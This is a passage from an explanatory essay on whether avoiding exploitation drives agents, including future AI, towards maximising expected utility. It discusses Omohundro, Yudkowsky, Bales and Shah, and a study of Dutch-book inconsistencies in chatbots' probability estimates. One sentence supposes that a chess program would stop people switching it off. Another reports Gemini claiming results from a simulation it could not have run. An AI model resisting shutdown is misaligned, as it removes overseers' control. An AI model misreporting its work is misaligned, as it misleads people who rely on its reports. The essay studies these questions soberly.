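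The experiments fit this reasonably well. People stopped reversing their preferences when Chu and Chu made them pay for it, but went on reversing them in Loomes and colleagues' auctions, where nobody exploited the inconsistency. Exploitable behaviour can persist even where exploiters are plentiful. Competing traders may bid their profits down to nothing, as in Laibson and Yariv's model, so that the behaviour costs too little to disappear. Or the victims may not notice what they are losing, as with the bank fees. The traders' competition has no obvious counterpart in nature, because parasites do not usually compete for a host by harming it less.

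Where there are shiny cars, selection would favour birds that ignore their reflections, but a bird can do that without ranking anything else consistently. Chu and Chu's subjects could likewise protect themselves just by asking less for long shots. Even if exploiters eventually found every weakness, selection would favour whatever stopped the losses most easily. That might be a habit of refusing strange offers or of sticking to a plan, and neither requires an animal or a person to maximise expected utility.

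## Software agents: would avoiding loss make them maximise expected utility?

Natural selection corrects an animal's odd preferences only after something has exploited them. Omohundro expected self-modifying software to correct its own preferences sooner. Such a program can work out that it would waste resources in a situation it has never met, and change itself in advance. If the bird that attacked its reflection in his family's bumper had been a self-improving machine, it could have worked out that reflections might fool it and changed itself before it met one.

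In his Summit talk, Omohundro said that this process would have the same result from any starting point, including neural networks, theorem provers and programs produced by simulated evolution. Each would try to remove its vulnerabilities. By his theorem, an agent without vulnerabilities maximises expected utility, so self-improvement would push all of these programs towards doing so.

At the Foresight workshop, Omohundro explained why a program would fix a flaw that nobody was exploiting. It should weigh the drawbacks of changing itself against the chance that the change will help. He argued that storing preferences as a utility function takes few resources and makes circular preferences impossible. For example, a program that stores a separate preference for every pair of 1,000 options needs 499,500 entries, some of which may form circles. With a utility function, it needs only 1,000 numbers.

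He concluded that people should choose the utility functions of advanced systems now, because a system without one would eventually choose its own. He admitted that real systems were unlikely to become fully rational. A fully rational system would have to rate every situation it might meet, including those that would make it give up its present concepts, as when someone decides that "green" should have been two colours. He called the problem of doing this with limited computing power "the central practical question".

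### Yudkowsky's dominated strategies

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of wasteful behaviour a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. No fixed value of an orange explains her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples each.

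Yudkowsky's other main example is Robert, who runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. If he saves as many lives as his budget allows, he will accept options below some price per life and refuse those above it, apart from options too large for his remaining budget. He therefore acts as if he had put a price on a life, even if he would never think of doing so.

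Robert can see all his options at once, but someone who gets offers one at a time can be consistent without keeping to fixed prices. Suppose Alice gives four apples for an orange on Monday and refuses to give two apples for another orange on Tuesday. She would have done better to wait, but she did not know about Tuesday's offer, and a second orange may be worth only one apple to her.

Yudkowsky's prediction about AI is more cautious than Omohundro's. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. In his 2015 Arbital article, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that if we can predict with little computation that a system will do something self-defeating, a strong and general enough process of improvement should already have removed that behaviour. Similarly, a club player knows that a chess champion sometimes makes mistakes but cannot predict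 the next one.

On this view, an advanced system may still have circular preferences that are too complicated for us to notice. We could treat it as consistent for our own purposes, but another AI might notice the circularity and exploit it. The prediction also depends on how the system became powerful. Somebody could build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware, without any process that removed its inconsistencies. If we found an inconsistency in a real system, a defender of the prediction could reply that the system had not yet improved enough. To test the prediction, we would have to agree beforehand how much improvement is enough.

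### Three premises

Bales turns this family of arguments into three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly as capable as people:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, a series of trades can lead an agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

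The first two premises imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms, and the representation theorem then implies that it will act like a maximiser. The third premise makes this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises as stated but looks for a weaker replacement for each.

He thinks the first premise is false, or at least unsupported, because nobody has found trades that guarantee a loss for every agent that violates continuity, such as the man who refuses every risk of death.

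Bales thinks AGI might share that man's willingness to pay to remove tiny risks. An AI that promotes wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It could then regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. Such an AI would not necessarily fall for a swindler who promised infinite value in return for £100. It would have to consider whether this was the best way to pursue infinite value with the money, and it probably would not be, since the swindler may be lying.

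Another possibility is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have proved representation theorems without it, and some without completeness either. But these theorems allow so many kinds of agent that they may predict very little. Bales also thinks keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption is worth considering. This would make the model easier to use, but its users would have to remember that the threat of exploitation does not justify assuming continuity.

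### When a flaw is not worth fixing

Omohundro's argument for the second premise relied on programs that rewrite themselves. Bales is not sure that AGI will rewrite itself to avoid exploitation, so he considers a broader argument. People will work hard to make AI capable, they will keep the most capable systems and abandon the others, and AI will help to produce better AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this should make AGI less exploitable. Bales agrees that it probably would, but doubts it would remove every weakness.

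He points out that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose a company's board has three members who vote on where to put its head office:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Berkeley | San Francisco | Palo Alto |
| Bob | San Francisco | Palo Alto | Berkeley |
| Carol | Palo Alto | Berkeley | San Francisco |

Each board member has a consistent ranking, but by two votes to one the board prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, the same circular preferences as Omohundro's traveller. Companies face fierce competition and still let their boards decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody exploits such preferences much or because voting has other advantages.

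Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, so it has more preferences that could conflict. He treats these points as reasons for doubt, not as proof.

His main argument compares the benefits of removing flaws with the drawbacks. A flaw does no harm unless somebody exploits it or events expose it. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter needs access to that mineral. Consistent preferences also don't protect an AI against lies, threats or traders who know more about the market, so a swindler who finds no circular preferences can still exploit it in other ways.

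Removing a flaw uses resources that the system could spend on something else. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody exploits a flaw in a program and takes $1,000. The expected loss is 10 cents a year. If finding and fixing the flaw takes $50 of computing time, the repair will take 500 years to pay for itself. A circular preference is more serious if a trader can exploit it repeatedly. Adversaries are also likely to look for such flaws, so past experience may understate the danger.

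One of Omohundro's own principles supports Bales. In his Summit talk, Omohundro said that a self-improving system would move resources between its parts until a little more of a resource would do equal good in each. He applied this to memory. A system should not use space to remember an experience that will never recur, because the memory cannot improve any later decision. By the same reasoning, a system should leave alone a flaw that nobody is likely to exploit, and stop looking for flaws when its effort would do more good elsewhere.

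Working out which action has the highest expected utility can also take a great deal of computation, even if the utility function takes little memory to store. A program that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. Checking them all at a billion plans a second would take more than 3,000 years. Some researchers argue that acting as if one maximised expected utility is no easier, since an agent that always did so would have solved the same problem. Bales does not think this settles the matter. A program can use a coarser description of the world or approximate the best answer, and expected utility theory may still describe it fairly well.

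An AI with circular preferences faces a less obvious problem when it designs its own successor. Suppose the AI has the traveller's preferences. To break the circle, it has to give its successor at least one preference that it does not share, such as preferring Berkeley to Palo Alto. The successor will then pay to move from Palo Alto to Berkeley. If the original AI cares where its successor ends up, it will see this as paying to make things worse, because it prefers Palo Alto. To remove a circle, an agent therefore has to decide which of its real preferences to give up.

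Bales suggests replacing the second premise with the weaker claim that efforts to improve AGI will push it towards being unexploitable, especially in situations that it meets often or in which people could take advantage of it. This is plausible, but making AGI less exploitable need not push it towards maximising expected utility. A program that gives both of Allais's answers could avoid exploitation by keeping to its plans. This might be easier for software than for people, because designers can make a program carry out a plan without reconsidering.

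### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that knowing all advanced software maximised expected utility might not help us predict at all what it would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. The traveller who pays $3 to get back his original lease maximises a function of this kind, and so does a program that prints the letter Q for ever.

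Bales accepts the objection and so rejects the third premise. He also gives a less contrived example, in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have liked bananas best at first, carrots best a little later and apples best after that. Each payment would then have bought it something it wanted, even though its preferences seem circular.

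Because outcomes can be described more finely, even someone who accepts the whole argument cannot use it to predict that an AI will not waste money. The same problem weakened the charge of irrationality earlier.

One answer is to settle what the agent wants before asking whether its choices are wasteful. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky takes for granted that Alice likes fruit and that Robert wants to save lives, and asks whether each could have achieved more of what they wanted. Similarly, if a program wants as much money as possible and does not care how it gets it, we can predict that a competent version will not pay three fees to return to where it started. But most of this prediction comes from knowing that the program wants money, and we hardly need a representation theorem to make it.

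Bales agrees that the argument needs limits on which utility functions an AGI could have. It also needs limits on the AGI's beliefs, since strange beliefs can explain almost any behaviour. The traveller's payments would make sense if he were convinced that the third swap would win him a fortune. Researchers might find suitable limits by studying present AI techniques, if AGI descends from them. They might also argue that AGI will have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute. Either way, they have to learn something about AGI first, whereas the original argument seemed to let them predict its behaviour while knowing almost nothing about it.

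For example, a utility function might count every chess game that a program wins, whenever and wherever it plays. A program with this function would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off, as Omohundro predicted. A program whose utility function counted only the current game would have much less reason to do either. Both programs maximise expected utility, so the difference in their behaviour comes from their utility functions.

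*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends part of the original argument against Shah. Grace uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She claims that the arguments show a force towards such behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that every advanced system will end up behaving this way. Her view is close to the weaker position that Bales reaches. He adds that knowing an AI's goals may tell us more than knowing that it fits the expected utility formula. He recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory and informal accounts of what the AI is trying to do.

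### Dutch books in language models' answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce probabilities as text, so researchers can check whether those probabilities are consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for three kinds of Dutch book in the answers of three models. They took questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark and wrote variants to make ten scenarios of each kind. The table shows one example of each from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the two questions in separate conversations.

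| What the test compares | First answer | Second answer | Loss on $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Somebody who is not a Democrat wins: 55% | 5 cents |
| An event and a narrower one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% | At least 20 cents |
| Two descriptions of one event | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 7 cents |

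If the model would trade at these prices, a bookmaker could exploit the first pair as he did the bettor whose prices for three horses added up to $1.20. For the second pair, he would sell the model the 75 per cent ticket for 80 cents and buy the 70 per cent ticket from it for 60 cents. If Russia controlled 80 per cent of Donbas, both tickets would pay and the model would lose 20 cents. If Russia controlled 72 per cent, only the 70 per cent ticket would pay, so the model would also owe $1 and lose $1.20 in total. For the third pair, the bookmaker would sell the model the more expensive ticket and buy the cheaper one from it. The payouts would cancel, so the model would lose the difference in price.

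When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, Filbry and colleagues found such inconsistencies in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When the models answered related questions in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier answers, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma 4 model. It also fell for the third model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an older model that does not reason step by step before it answers.

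Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. This resembles Armendt's divided mind, except that each part of the model may be quite consistent. An earlier study by Zhu and Griffiths (2024) also found inconsistent judgements, but only in simple problems with two events.

The rates for separate conversations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues count even tiny mismatches as violations. They also used a setting that makes the models' answers vary at random, so a model could give different numbers even for the same question in the same words. And some of the pairs do not describe exactly the same event. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal voting, and the second is whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions.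 Qwen gave the first a 70 per cent chance and the second 60 per cent. That could be reasonable, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

These tests check beliefs rather than preferences, so a model could pass all three and still have circular preferences or give both of Allais's answers.

### From inconsistent answers to losses

The models in these tests lost nothing, because nobody placed a bet. Each model was told to act as an expert forecaster and reply with a single number. To lose to a Dutch book, it would also need money and would have to buy and sell bets at the probabilities it had stated.

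A company could create these conditions by letting many copies of a model bet from one account. A bookmaker could sell one copy the ticket on a Democrat for 50 cents and another copy the opposite ticket for 55. Neither copy would have contradicted itself, but the account would lose 5 cents. The company could prevent this by keeping a record of every price its copies had quoted, or by making them charge more for a ticket than they would pay for it. Filbry and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs, so that they stay consistent between conversations.

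The same study did find that models performed worse in practice when they revised their probabilities badly. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from a list of eight by choosing among six experiments, knowing how likely each protein was to produce each result. In the other, it had to guess an animal in a game of Twenty Questions. Filbry and colleagues compared five models with an ideal reasoner that updated its probabilities by the standard rule. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, they finished with much less probability on the right answer than the ideal reasoner. The average gap rose above 30 percentage points for every model in both tasks.

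Reasoning helped a great deal. In one example with four proteins, the correct probability for the leading candidate after one experiment was 96.7 per cent. Gemma gave 64.3 per cent without reasoning and 96.7 per cent with it. With reasoning, it also matched the ideal reasoner across the simpler protein task. In a harder version that requires approximate calculation, Gemini did badly by reasoning alone, and in one case it reported results from a simulation it could not have run. When it could write and run code, it matched the ideal reasoner.

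A model that identifies fewer proteins loses something useful on average, but this is not a sure loss. A model that jumps to a conclusion after one experiment will sometimes be right and beat the ideal reasoner. To guarantee a loss, a bookmaker would have to use Lewis's strategy against agents who plan to change their odds in the wrong way. Suppose the model would bet at the correct odds before the experiment, and the result that led Gemma to say 64.3 per cent had a 10 per cent chance of occurring. The sure loss on a $1 ticket would be the gap of 32.4 cents multiplied by 0.1, or about 3 cents.

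Lewis's bookmaker needs to know in advance how the bettor will respond to each possible result, which is easier to find out when the bettor is software. Anyone can download a model such as Gemma or Qwen, show a copy each result and see what it answers, though the answers may vary between runs. Bales mentions a similar worry, that an adversary who obtained an AI's source code might find the AI easier to exploit.

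The models' reasoning also shows that consistency can take a lot of computation. After reaching the correct probabilities in the simpler protein task, the models typically went on rechecking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. Filbry and colleagues note that this is far more computation than the task needs, and that the excess would add up for a system that revises its beliefs after every experiment. If a mistake would cost only 3 cents, a program that weighs such trade-offs as Omohundro described might do better to accept a rougher answer.
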